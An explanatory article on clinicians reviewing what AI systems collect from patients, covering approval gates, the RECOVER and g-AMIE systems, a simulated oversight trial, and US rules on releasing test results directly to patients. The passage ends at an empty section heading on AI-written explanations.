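# Clinician review of patient data collected by AI: who sees it first, and who decides what is passed on

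## How AI collects patient data and where a clinician can stand in the way

In clinician review of AI-collected patient data, a doctor, nurse or therapist checks what an AI system has learned about a patient before the material goes any further. The data consists of information the system gathers from or about the patient, such as interview answers, symptom reports, sensor readings and recorded visits, and the summaries and conclusions it draws from that information. Most of the disagreement is about the conclusions. Few people object to a patient rereading her own answers, but more object to her seeing a list of diagnoses that software has inferred from them.

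Many of these systems have an approval gate, a step where the software holds its output until a clinician approves, edits or rejects it. The gatekeeper decides what passes the gate, to whom and when. This is usually a clinician, but it can be the patient.

### Where the data comes from

A growing share of the patient data AI collects comes from interviews before a visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic within the next five days. AMIE asked about the complaint, revised a list of possible diagnoses as the patient answered, summarized what it had understood so the patient could correct it, and then told the patient what the problem might be. The clinician received a transcript and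 a summary. Other tools have narrower uses. In *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion*, Fraile Navarro and Peleg (2026) built an agent that fills in a standard back-pain questionnaire by discussing one topic at a time, so that a single answer can complete several items. The chatbot in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) gives the patient a summary and a ranked list of questions to ask.

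Clinicians were monitoring patients at home before chatbots existed. Jayakumar, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping and Patient-Generated Health Data for Outcome Measurement in Surgical Care*, found 224 studies that had collected data from surgical patients' phones and wearable sensors, and 94% of the studies did so after the operation. Most of the devices tracked movement or took body measurements. A step counter can show that a patient has stopped walking, but not that her wound hurts. Language models now make it practical to ask her about pain every day.

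Chatbots also collect data between therapy sessions. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) describes Limbic Care, an app that five services in Britain's National Health Service offered to people in group therapy. The therapist assigns exercises and the patient works through them in a chat, while safety software and the company's research team monitor the conversations. Many people also use chatbots on their own initiative. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) analyses Reddit posts by users who planned their next session with ChatGPT, tracked their progress with it and practised exercises. A therapist then learns only what the user chooses to share.

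Two more sources need less from the patient. An ambient scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the clinician's note from the recording. In image screening, a camera photographs a retina or a patch of skin, and software reports, sometimes in a single line, whether the picture warrants a referral.

### RECOVER: one system from end to end

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RECOVER*, designed a monitoring system for people who have gone home after surgery for gastrointestinal cancer, when a leak or sepsis can still kill them. Once a day the patient talks to a language model through an Amazon smart speaker. The model asks 13 questions that cancer staff helped to write, on topics including breathing, fever, black stools, sharp pain, wound drainage, eating and mood, and follows up when the patient answers "yes". Before each reply, it has to list which of the 13 topics it has not yet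 covered. Without that step, it tended to treat "I'm feeling great" as an answer to every question. In tests with a patient who reported no particular discomfort, it covered 56% of the topics without the list and about 94% with it.

The assistant may explain what constipation means, but its final instructions forbid it to assess the patient or give medical instructions. An early version told a patient that she was "maintaining well", and a patient coordinator objected that this was a clinical assessment.

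After the conversation, one module extracts the answers to the fixed questions and another summarises everything else. Staff see the results on a web dashboard that lists patients in order of severity and marks each symptom with a coloured dot. Clicking a dot opens the matching passage in the raw log. Staff fixed the severity levels in advance and did not trust patients to set them. Any shortness of breath shows as "most severe", even when rated 1 out of 10, because a doctor on the design team had met too many stoical patients who called a dangerous symptom manageable. Staff can change a severity level, add notes and mark a patient as reviewed.

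RECOVER asked patients questions and showed its conclusions to the clinic on a dashboard that patients could not access. One coordinator who tried the dashboard suggested giving patients access, along with a button for messaging the doctor's office. The evidence on safety is thin. Fifteen patients used RECOVER for 15 days, and two annotators found no assessments, hallucinations or misunderstandings in a random sample of 200 conversational turns. Finding none in 200 turns is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%, which is high for a system that talks to every patient every day.

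### Two gates and how to build them

AI output can go to the patient or into the medical record, and a designer can put a gate in front of either. The patient gate controls messages, possible diagnoses and instructions, which can't be taken back once the patient has read them. The record gate controls what other clinicians will later act on, perhaps years later and without knowing that software wrote it. An ambient scribe needs only the record gate, where the clinician corrects and signs the draft. But many clinics show signed notes on a patient portal (the website or app where patients read their records and message their clinic), so a note that passes the record gate may also reach the patient within minutes.

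The most basic choice is whether a clinician reviews the AI's work before or after it takes effect. Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah, is meant to move from the first approach to the second. In its first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and in its second, a clinician reviews the renewal soon after the AI has issued it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the plan is to review 250 requests in each group of medicines before release and the next 1,000 after it, and then to let the AI work alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still checking every order. Review after release saves the patient a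 wait, but a reviewer who finds a mistake may have to get back a medicine that the patient has already collected.

The designer must also decide whether the clinician watches the chat live or reads it afterwards. Under live supervision, a clinician follows the chat in real time and can interrupt. In the Boston study, a physician watched each chat by screen sharing, unseen by the patient, and was instructed to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI badly upset the patient, or if the patient asked to end it. No chat met any of these conditions. The physician did speak up in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live supervision requires a physician's attention for the whole of every chat.

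Asynchronous oversight costs less. The clinician reviews the case after the AI has finished with the patient but before its advice goes out. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that works this way and gives the doctor a draft message and a SOAP note. A SOAP note is a standard clinical note in four parts: subjective (the patient's own account), objective (examination findings and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (what to do next). A text interview can fill in the subjective part well but hardly any of the objective part, because nobody has examined the patient.

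Clinicians can review all of an AI's interactions or only a chosen or flagged share. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) recounts that in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, clinicians read every message after the bot sent it and corrected false medical advice. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that the company would check a random 10% of interactions once a group of medicines had passed its first 250. A random 10% sample gives a fair estimate of how often the AI errs, but it leaves about 90% of the errors unread. Flagging can work better for the individual patient, provided that someone foresaw the kind of case that goes wrong.

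Last, the designer decides what the gatekeeper may do. A clinician who can only approve or reject has to throw out a whole message over one bad sentence, or let the sentence through. Letting the clinician edit solves this but takes longer. Letting the clinician withhold data leads to selective sharing, which means passing on only part of what was collected. Patients can also share selectively with clinicians, and they differ in how much they want to hold back. Participants in *Relational Mediators* (2025), a study of chatbots in psychotherapy, asked for fine-grained control over what their therapists would see. A participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), which interviewed people with mental health disorders, wanted ChatGPT to tell the therapist the participant's "actual thoughts" so the therapist would understand sooner.

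### One headache, four routes

Ruth, an invented patient, is 52 and has had a new headache for three weeks. At nine on Monday evening she finishes an interview with her clinic's chatbot. She has told it that the pain is worst when she wakes, that she takes ibuprofen most days, and that she has been drinking heavily since her husband moved out. The software writes a summary, ranks tension headache first among the possible causes and a brain tumour last, and recommends an examination within a week.

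Under full approval, Ruth at first sees only a thank-you and a list of warning signs that mean she should go to an emergency department. Her doctor opens the case at noon on Tuesday and reads the transcript, the summary and the draft message. The doctor deletes the line about a tumour, moves the examination up to Wednesday and sends the message. Ruth receives it after a 15-hour wait and never learns what the draft said.

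Under direct release, the patient receives the AI's output, or a test result, without waiting for a clinician. Ruth reads the whole list, including the tumour, on Monday night. The doctor gets a copy and may open it on Tuesday, just before the visit, or not at all. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned in the Boston study, clinicians reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

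Sampled review also lets Ruth read everything on Monday night. What happens next depends on the sampling rule. If the software flags new headaches in people over 50, a clinician sees her case on Tuesday morning and can phone her to bring the examination forward. If clinicians read one case in ten at random, there is a nine in ten chance that none of them reads hers before she arrives.

With patient-selected sharing, Ruth sees the summary first, deletes the sentence about drinking and sends the rest. On Tuesday the doctor reads about a headache and a lot of ibuprofen, and cannot tell that anything is missing unless the designer chose to mark deletions. The omission could matter because heavy drinking while taking ibuprofen raises the risk of stomach bleeding. Patient-selected sharing determines only what the doctor sees, so the clinic still has to decide whether Ruth gets the list of causes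 that night or after approval.

### Where the gate comes from

Doctors were approving other clinicians' work long before chatbots existed. Physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients with considerable independence while the physician stays accountable for the diagnosis and the plan. In some settings, a senior doctor must co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. Vedadi and colleagues based their design on these practices and extended the co-signature to every piece of individual medical advice. They note that the practices follow no standard protocol and vary by jurisdiction. They can vary even within one clinic. At the Boston clinic, residents needed an attending physician's oversight for their plans, while nurse practitioners worked without it. When a resident saw the patient, AMIE's transcript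 went to the resident and not to the supervisor.

Miner, Shah and colleagues (2019) noted in *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* that therapists rarely record sessions except in training institutions, where a supervisor listens to the trainee's work. They described four arrangements, ranging from humans only to AI only. One of the two intermediate arrangements was "AI delivered, human supervised", which they expected to widen access to care, but only as far as supervisors' time allowed.

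Doctors used to see test results before patients did because of office habit. The laboratory sent the result to the doctor who had ordered the test, and the doctor phoned the patient, often only if something was wrong. Nobody designed this as a safety measure, but it meant that bad news came with an explanation. Patient portals ended this practice, and in the United States a federal rule now favours the immediate release of most results.

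### Four positions

Some clinicians and developers want a clinician to approve everything before it reaches the patient, because they consider advice to a particular patient a licensed professional's act, whoever drafts it. Advocates of direct release argue that the information belongs to the patient and that waiting also does harm. Others would shift oversight from individual clinicians to system-wide testing, monitoring and sampled review, because no one can read every AI conversation carefully. Supporters of patient control think patients should decide how much of their data a clinician sees. This view is compatible with any of the others, since it concerns what is sent to the clinic and they mainly concern what is sent back to the patient.

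Much of the disagreement is about facts. An approval gate protects Ruth only if her doctor notices when the draft is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a correction, makes that less likely. Review also takes up clinicians' time and makes patients wait, and a clinic has to weigh both against the errors it prevents. It could raise or lower adherence, meaning how far patients do what was recommended, such as attending a referral, taking a medicine or completing a programme. Ruth may be more willing to turn up on Wednesday because her doctor asked her to, or she may lose interest while she waits for the message. If the doctor approves advice that later proves wrong, someone has to determine whether the doctor, the clinic or the software company is responsible.

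## The case for clinician approval before anything reaches the patient

The case for approving everything starts from the law, which in many countries allows only a licensed professional to tell a particular person what is wrong with her and what to do about it. Stutz and Harris (2025) conclude in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, a post on Google's research blog, that a licensed professional has to approve an AI's diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it. Software can still ask a patient when her headache began and explain what a tension headache is without a licence, but telling her that she probably has one is a doctor's job.

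A legal rule determines who may give advice, but it doesn't show that the restriction helps patients, and a legislature can change it. Utah already plans to relax its rule in stages for prescription renewals. Supporters of approval therefore also point out that a licensed doctor has trained for years and that a medical board can suspend one who signs dangerous advice. Vedadi and colleagues compare their AI to a nurse practitioner working in what American clinics call collaborative practice, where a written agreement sets out which tasks are the nurse's. The physician stays accountable, so if Ruth gets worse on Wednesday night, she knows whose advice she was following. The doctor's signature means that one identifiable person has agreed to answer for the advice, though it doesn't settle who would pay if the advice was wrong.

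Doctors also know things that the patient never typed. Ruth's doctor may remember that she had the same headaches during an earlier crisis, or that she tends to play down pain. The doctor can also examine her, which a chatbot can't. Ravi Tripathi, a physician interviewed in a video from Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), said that AI "doesn't understand your story". He recommends that patients ask an AI detailed questions, using their own health data, and take the answers to their doctor for the diagnosis.

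Many physicians oppose patients using AI for clinical judgement. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors. Most accepted that patients use AI for health questions, within limits, but nearly half said they would never want patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results. More than 80% of the same doctors use AI in their own work, so they seem to object more to patients using it with no doctor in between than to the software itself.

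The argument from context holds only if the reviewing clinician knows the patient, though, as Ruth's own doctor does. A doctor whom a telehealth company hires to work through a queue of transcripts has only the information about her that the AI has, and can add medical judgement but no further knowledge of her history.

Approval before release can also catch an error before it harms the patient. In one test of g-AMIE, the version of AMIE that Google built for asynchronous oversight, the software missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A real patient who received that assessment directly might have stayed at home with a condition that can need surgery. A doctor who reads the transcript first can add the missing pain and reorder the possible diagnoses, although doctors miss some errors in AI drafts. Sampled review might find the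 same mistake a week later, which would help only later patients.

### What patients say they want

Supporters of approval can also cite public opinion. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that in a Gallup survey published in November 2026, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, a blog post that appears to draw on the same survey, reports that 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable. Yesil says this is 20 points too low, which would put the figure for patients at about 56%.

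The result gives prior approval less support than it seems to, because a clinician can override a decision without having approved it beforehand. If Ruth read the AI's list on Monday night and her doctor phoned on Tuesday to correct it, the doctor would have reviewed and overridden the AI after Ruth had already seen the list. Someone who favours direct release with a doctor on call could cite the same figure.

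The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that people accept AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally want a human to review its work. According to a news report on the survey, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable. Even for translating health information, 52% in the same report wanted human review and 26% were content without it.

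The gap between the two polls probably comes from the wording. Gallup's respondents were thinking of a clinician who can overrule the AI, while "relied on" suggests one who doesn't. If so, patients want a doctor who uses that power, and one who approves every draft would not reassure them for long. Comfort also varies with income. In Pew's data, 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults.

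In a survey by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 40% of respondents were comfortable using AI in their health care, yet 51% said they used it to make important health decisions without consulting their doctor. A clinic can require approval only for what its own software sends, so if Ruth gets tired of waiting on Monday night, she can paste her symptoms into another chatbot.

### How g-AMIE withholds its advice

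g-AMIE, short for guardrailed AMIE, takes a full medical history without giving the patient any advice that requires a licence. Vedadi and colleagues call this "individualized medical advice" and define it as either of two things. One is a diagnosis fitted to the patient from her symptoms, history or test results. The other is a recommendation fitted to her needs, and it includes tests, referrals and changes in lifestyle as well as treatment. If g-AMIE told Ruth to drink less, that would count.

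The software consists of several agents, meaning separate instances of a language model with different instructions. All of them run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases:

1. **Intake.** The agent asks about the main complaint, its history, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it has learned. It moves on when it has enough for a first differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
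2. **Testing the list.** The agent now revises the differential at every turn and chooses questions that would separate one candidate from another. With Ruth it might ask whether she has been vomiting or seeing double, since a tension headache wouldn't explain either. The phase ends when the agent is confident in its list or reaches another turn limit.
3. **Conclusion.** The agent presents its summary to the patient, asks her to correct it and invites questions. It then tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

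By the second phase, the software has a list of diagnoses that it must not mention, even if worried patients ask what they might have. An agent that tends to be helpful may answer despite its instructions. So a second agent, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. Its prompt contains the definition of individualized advice and many examples, and the developers tuned it on older AMIE conversations in which medical students had marked the advice. The guardrail agent rewrites any reply that contains such advice, but at most three times per turn, so that the patient doesn't wait too long. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

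After the interview, a third agent writes the SOAP note. It starts with the subjective and objective parts, which only summarise the conversation, and then infers the assessment and plan from them. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient with the proposed diagnosis and next steps. This order is meant to keep the agent from missing facts in the middle of a long conversation.

The overseeing physician reviews all this on a web page that the developers call the clinician cockpit. The transcript is on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the draft message, but not the transcript. The physician then either sends the message, with or without changes, or sends a standard text that asks the patient to come in for a follow-up consultation.

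Ten outpatient physicians helped design the page. The researchers asked them to imagine the AI as a resident who checks in by text before finishing with a patient, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch the screen they would want. All ten asked for the SOAP format and the full transcript, so they could see how the AI reached its conclusions.

Other companies have placed clinician review at a different stage. Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan, works under near-live supervision (Vedadi et al.). A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. Mo can therefore serve only as many patients as its doctors can follow, whereas g-AMIE can interview patients overnight and clinicians can review the cases in the morning.

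### The simulated trial

The researchers tested g-AMIE in an objective structured clinical examination, a format medical schools use to test students with actors playing patients. An examination laboratory wrote 60 scenarios, each with a known diagnosis, a list of correct next steps and ten warning signs to ask about. Half of the conditions were ones that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle on their own.

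Each actor played the same scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 doctors were early in their careers, with a median of four and a half years of experience. The ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants had somewhat more. Under the same limits as g-AMIE, both groups took a history without giving individual advice, then wrote a SOAP note and a message for the patient.

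Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers. They did not know whether a case came from g-AMIE or a human, and the researchers told them to work as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Finally, 19 independent physicians rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions. Vedadi and colleagues report these results:

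| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Definitely gave such advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

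The first two rows differ because raters could mark a remark as possible advice, as one did when g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful. The line between information and advice is hard to draw, and only one rater judged each conversation. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns of older AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. This difficulty matters for the legal argument because a rule that reserves individual advice for doctors needs a boundary that doctors can recognise. The zero comes from 60 conversations, so the true rate of definite breaches could still be as high as about 5%.

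g-AMIE did much better than the clinician groups on diagnosis, and its list included the correct condition in 91.7% of scenarios. Its questions also covered 64.2% of the warning signs, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two clinician groups, though nobody expects a good doctor to ask about all ten. Plans were weaker in every group. By an automated count, g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the correct next steps, while each clinician group's covered less than 35%.

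The independent physicians rated the combined work of g-AMIE and its overseer as good in 68.3% of scenarios, compared with 35.0% for the doctors' cases and 43.3% for those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including on politeness and empathy.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study, so a doctor could review about ten cases in the time she needs for six consultations. That is a useful gain, but the number of patients still depends on the number of doctors. Asynchronous oversight therefore eases the bottleneck of clinicians' availability, although Vedadi and colleagues argue that it removes it. The time comparison is rough, since different doctors took part in the two studies, and it leaves out the follow-up consultations that overseers requested in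 four of the 60 cases.

### What the physicians' edits did

The last row of the table weakens the case for approval. Overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The same overseers improved the diagnoses in human drafts more often, in 12 of the doctors' cases and ten of the other group's.

Part of the explanation is that there was less to fix. When the right condition is already first on the list, an edit can leave it there or make things worse. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean. Ratings vary partly by chance, so a draft that scored unusually well the first time will tend to score lower the second time, even if the edit changed nothing of substance. That could account for some of the 13 cases, but it's hard to see how it could turn the overall result into evidence that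 editing helps.

The overseers' edits often had aims that the diagnostic score didn't measure. g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the humans, and many edits shortened them, for instance by deleting the reasons for the differential diagnosis. Other edits told the patient to seek more urgent care, or removed details invented by the software. Invented details appeared at similar rates in all three groups (12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the doctors and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants), and the overseers were consistently able to correct them. Their edits also tended to improve the advice on follow-up but worsen the choice of tests. A supporter of approval can fairly say that its purpose is to remove errors such as invented symptoms, regardless of its effect on the average score.

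The independent physicians considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's 60 cases. In 26 of the other 30, they thought the overseer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining four, they thought there was too little information to send one. They approved of a smaller share of the decisions on human drafts, 40.0% and 28.3% in the two clinician groups, so the poor decisions can't be explained by something peculiar to AI drafts.

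The raters had an advantage because they could see the scenario's correct answer and the overseers could not. They may also have pictured a different setting. The screen didn't state whether the patient had contacted an emergency department or a family practice, and a message that suits the first may be wrong for the second. Even so, about half the time, experienced physicians disagreed about whether other experienced physicians had handled a case properly. Requiring approval gives the patient one doctor's opinion of the draft, and a second doctor might well have changed it differently.

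In interviews afterwards, seven of the overseers said editing was mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, the next clinician and whoever handles the billing all at once. They wanted g-AMIE to record the patient's history in bullet points instead of a long paragraph. They also wanted more than two ways to finish a case, such as phoning the patient, ordering a blood test or calling an ambulance. They might have made some decisions differently with those options.

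These complaints suggest a need for a better screen and some training, which supporters of approval could accept without giving up their position. But the result undermines a simpler version of that position, that a competent doctor's review of a draft can only help. The overseers would have produced better diagnoses if they had known when to leave g-AMIE's unchanged.

### Actors, text chat and an unfamiliar task

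The trial cannot test the argument from context, because the overseers had never met the patients and had no medical records for them. They worked from a transcript, which the AI also had. Their edits might have helped more if they had known the patients. The result applies better to a remote doctor working through a company's queue than to Ruth's own physician.

The trial also provides little evidence about automation bias. The overseers did not know which drafts came from software, so they had no special reason to trust or distrust them. In a real clinic they would know, and might approve a polished draft without checking it carefully. Physicians in the trial made something closer to the opposite mistake, changing diagnoses that were already good.

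Actors are easier to interview than real patients because they have a script containing the relevant facts and no reason to hide things such as how much they drink. They also don't act on the advice they receive, so the researchers could measure the quality of a message but not whether it harmed anyone. This is a serious gap because much of the case for approval rests on rare, dangerous errors. If g-AMIE made one such error in 500 conversations, a trial with 60 scenarios would probably contain none, and the overseers would have had no chance to catch one.

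The clinicians were also doing an unfamiliar job. Medical schools teach students to connect each question to a possible diagnosis, and primary care doctors are used to telling patients what they think. Asking them to withhold their views may have disrupted their reasoning as well as their conversation. Neither the comparison groups nor the overseers had training for the task. Stutz and Harris say that the trial probably underestimates clinicians considerably and that readers should not take it to mean that g-AMIE is superior to them. This is a notable caution from a company testing its own product, with its own employees as authors. Lack of training may be common outside the trial too. Yesil reports that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year but only 20% had received formal training in it.

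Later work suggests how much text chat handicapped the human clinicians. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot in which AMIE and primary care doctors saw patient actors by text, audio and video. On automated scores for history-taking, the doctors got 57.5% when they typed and 77.5% when they talked, while AMIE got 78.3% both times. AMIE's lead therefore fell from about 21 points to less than 1 once the doctors could speak, although the pilot was small and the margins of error are wide. Some of g-AMIE's advantage in the earlier trial may have come from clinicians having to type, and so may some of the time that oversight appeared to save.

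Speech helped the doctors' diagnoses less. They scored between 75% and 80% on clinical reasoning in all three formats, while AMIE scored at least 90%. Video helped both AMIE and the doctors observe and examine the patient. AMIE's score for this rose from 42.5% with text to 70.4% with video, and the doctors' score rose from 26.2% to 55.0%. A later version of g-AMIE with a camera could fill in more of the objective part of the SOAP note, the only part where the human clinicians had done better.

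The Boston clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues has since tested AMIE with real patients, but without an approval gate.

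## The case for giving patients their information directly

In the Boston study, AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses up to five days before they saw a clinician, without anyone approving it first. Supporters of direct release would make this routine, arguing that the information belongs to the patient. In their view, Ruth supplied every fact in Monday night's summary, and the conclusions are about her body, so the clinic should have to justify keeping them from her. The argument is more convincing for data, such as Ruth's blood count, than for inferences, such as a ranked list of possible causes. A right to her own data doesn't obviously include a right to every unchecked guess that software makes from it.

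Holding information back also makes patients wait, which many find hard. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2025) reports how often patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville logged in to look for results that hadn't arrived. Patients did this for 26% of the results they eventually read, and for 39% of the most sensitive ones, such as pathology reports. Some checked 16 times or more. Vanderbilt was already releasing every result as soon as it was ready, so a clinician's review would have made them wait longer. Checking a portal is a rough sign of worry at best, but *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a systematic review, also links delays to frustration, anxiety and avoidance.

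Gatekeepers also treat patients unequally. Before 2021, each American health system decided which results to hold and for how long, so patients at different hospitals could wait different lengths of time for the same biopsy result. Vanderbilt held thyroid tests for one day, radiology reports for three, tests for sexually transmitted infections for seven and pathology reports for 14. Direct release has inequalities too. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) analysed a national survey of 6,045 adults with recent test results. Among college graduates, 71% had read results on a portal before hearing from a clinician, compared with 31% of people who hadn't finished high school.

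### The US rule against holding results back

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. The rule implementing this ban has applied since April 2021. Hospitals generally comply by posting each result on the patient portal as soon as it enters the record, whether or not a doctor has seen it. The government can penalise providers who knowingly and unreasonably interfere with access, and it issued an enforcement alert in September 2025, according to the federal web page *Information Blocking*.

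A federal fact sheet, *Information Blocking Exceptions* (2022), lists eight exceptions, one of which covers preventing harm. In *FAQ Topics* (2021), federal officials said hospitals can't use this exception to delay all results for a few days while doctors check them. To use it, the doctor who orders a test must decide, in good faith and for that particular patient, that withholding the result would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety. The doctor can decide this when ordering the test, because the range of possible results is already known. The hold must meet four other conditions. A hold that doesn't meet them isn't automatically illegal, but officials would judge it on its own facts.

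The malpractice insurer Curi advises doctors that they can't delay a diagnosis just because they expect it to devastate the patient, unless the news is also likely to put someone in physical danger. Doctors may ask patients whether they would rather wait, but only 28% of the patients studied by Richwine and colleagues recalled having a choice. Those with more education and better digital skills were more likely to get one.

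Some lawmakers think the rule goes too far. Texas allows a 72-hour delay for certain results so that a clinician can speak to the patient first, and a federal proposal would allow a similar delay, according to the hospital system Novant Health. The American Medical Association's *Refining rules on data release can prevent harm to patients* cites with approval California's restrictions on the electronic release of some radiology results.

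The federal guidance on delays concerns tests that a clinician has ordered. It gives Ruth a strong claim to see a blood test result on the night it arrives. Her claim to see a chatbot's list of diagnoses is weaker, since the list may not be part of her record yet.

### After the holds ended

*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study in which, after results began to be released immediately, patients viewed four times as many results before a clinician had discussed them and sent doctors twice as many messages within six hours of looking. The paper also reports a survey of 8,139 portal users at four academic medical centers. Of these, 96% wanted to keep receiving results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them, and the share was almost as high among people with abnormal results. But 16.5% of people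 with abnormal results became more worried after looking, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results.

In the same survey, 13% said nobody had ever contacted them about their result. Some of them might never have seen it if a clinician had needed to release it. Support among patients in general is probably lower than 96%, because fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and all who did had already chosen to read results online.

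*Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger survey, covering 13,898 Vanderbilt patients whose portal records confirmed that they had opened their results. Of these patients, 28% recalled being at least somewhat worried while waiting, and only 4.6% felt worse after looking. Most (88%) said they would look immediately next time, as did nearly 80% of those who had felt worse. Patients reported their earlier worry after they knew the result, so relief or bad news may have affected how they remembered it.

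Suresh and colleagues found no significant link between abnormal results and increased anxiety. This seems to contradict the 2023 survey, but the two studies probably measured different things. In 2023, patients said whether they thought their result was normal. The newer study used the flags in the medical record, and two-thirds of patients had at least one abnormal result. Many of those results must have been trivial, and patients presumably worry about results that look bad to them. The exception in the newer study was tests that could diagnose cancer, for which the odds of feeling worse were about 55% higher.

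Patients have continued to send messages after test results are released. Steitz, Guide and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*, examined 829,902 results of common tests that Vanderbilt patients opened in 2024. Patients saw 69% of these results before their clinicians did. Of the opened results, 17% were followed by a message within a day, compared with 7% of results that patients never opened, so reading results can't account for every message. After Vanderbilt added a plain description of each test and a graphic of the normal range in August 2024, the share of results followed by a message barely changed, from 17.5% to 17.3%. A standard description can explain what Ruth's liver test measures, but not what her result means after weeks of heavy drinking.

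### Distress and misreading

Critics of immediate release say that many patients come away frightened or misinformed, a concern experts raised in *As more patients access health records online, many come away confused* (Jones and Shea, August 2026). In an AMA survey of 1,000 patients, fewer than half wanted their information immediately, and 65% wanted to speak to their physician before getting life-changing results. This can be reconciled with the 96% in the 2023 survey, because a patient who wants her cholesterol result immediately may still want a doctor to tell her about a tumour. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* cites a study in which parents of children with cancer also preferred to hear abnormal results from the child's doctor.

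The data justify concern about a minority of patients and a few kinds of test, but give little support for delaying every result. The scoping review *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* reports that more than three-quarters of patients on one portal with a choice of delays chose one day for laboratory results, the shortest on offer. Bad news also upsets people when it comes by phone or in person. None of these surveys compared patients who read a result first with similar patients who heard it first from a doctor, so nobody can say how much of the worry comes from the portal. Hospitals have offered little to the patients who do feel worse. Chen-Tan Lin, a co-author of the 2023 survey, told UCHealth, in *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety*, that "we do not do a good job helping the 8% with their worry."

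The risk that patients will misread their results is harder to dismiss. In the national survey, 66% of patients who had read results before hearing from a clinician said they understood them well or very well, while 89% of patients said clinicians usually or always explain things clearly during visits. Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026) reports a more reassuring study, in which only 6.6% had poor comprehension of what their results meant for their care. The figures probably differ because Richwine and colleagues counted the middle answer, "fairly well", as a failure to understand. Both figures rely on patients' own reports, so a patient who confidently mistook a dangerous result for a harmless one would count as having understood it.

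### Explanations written by AI

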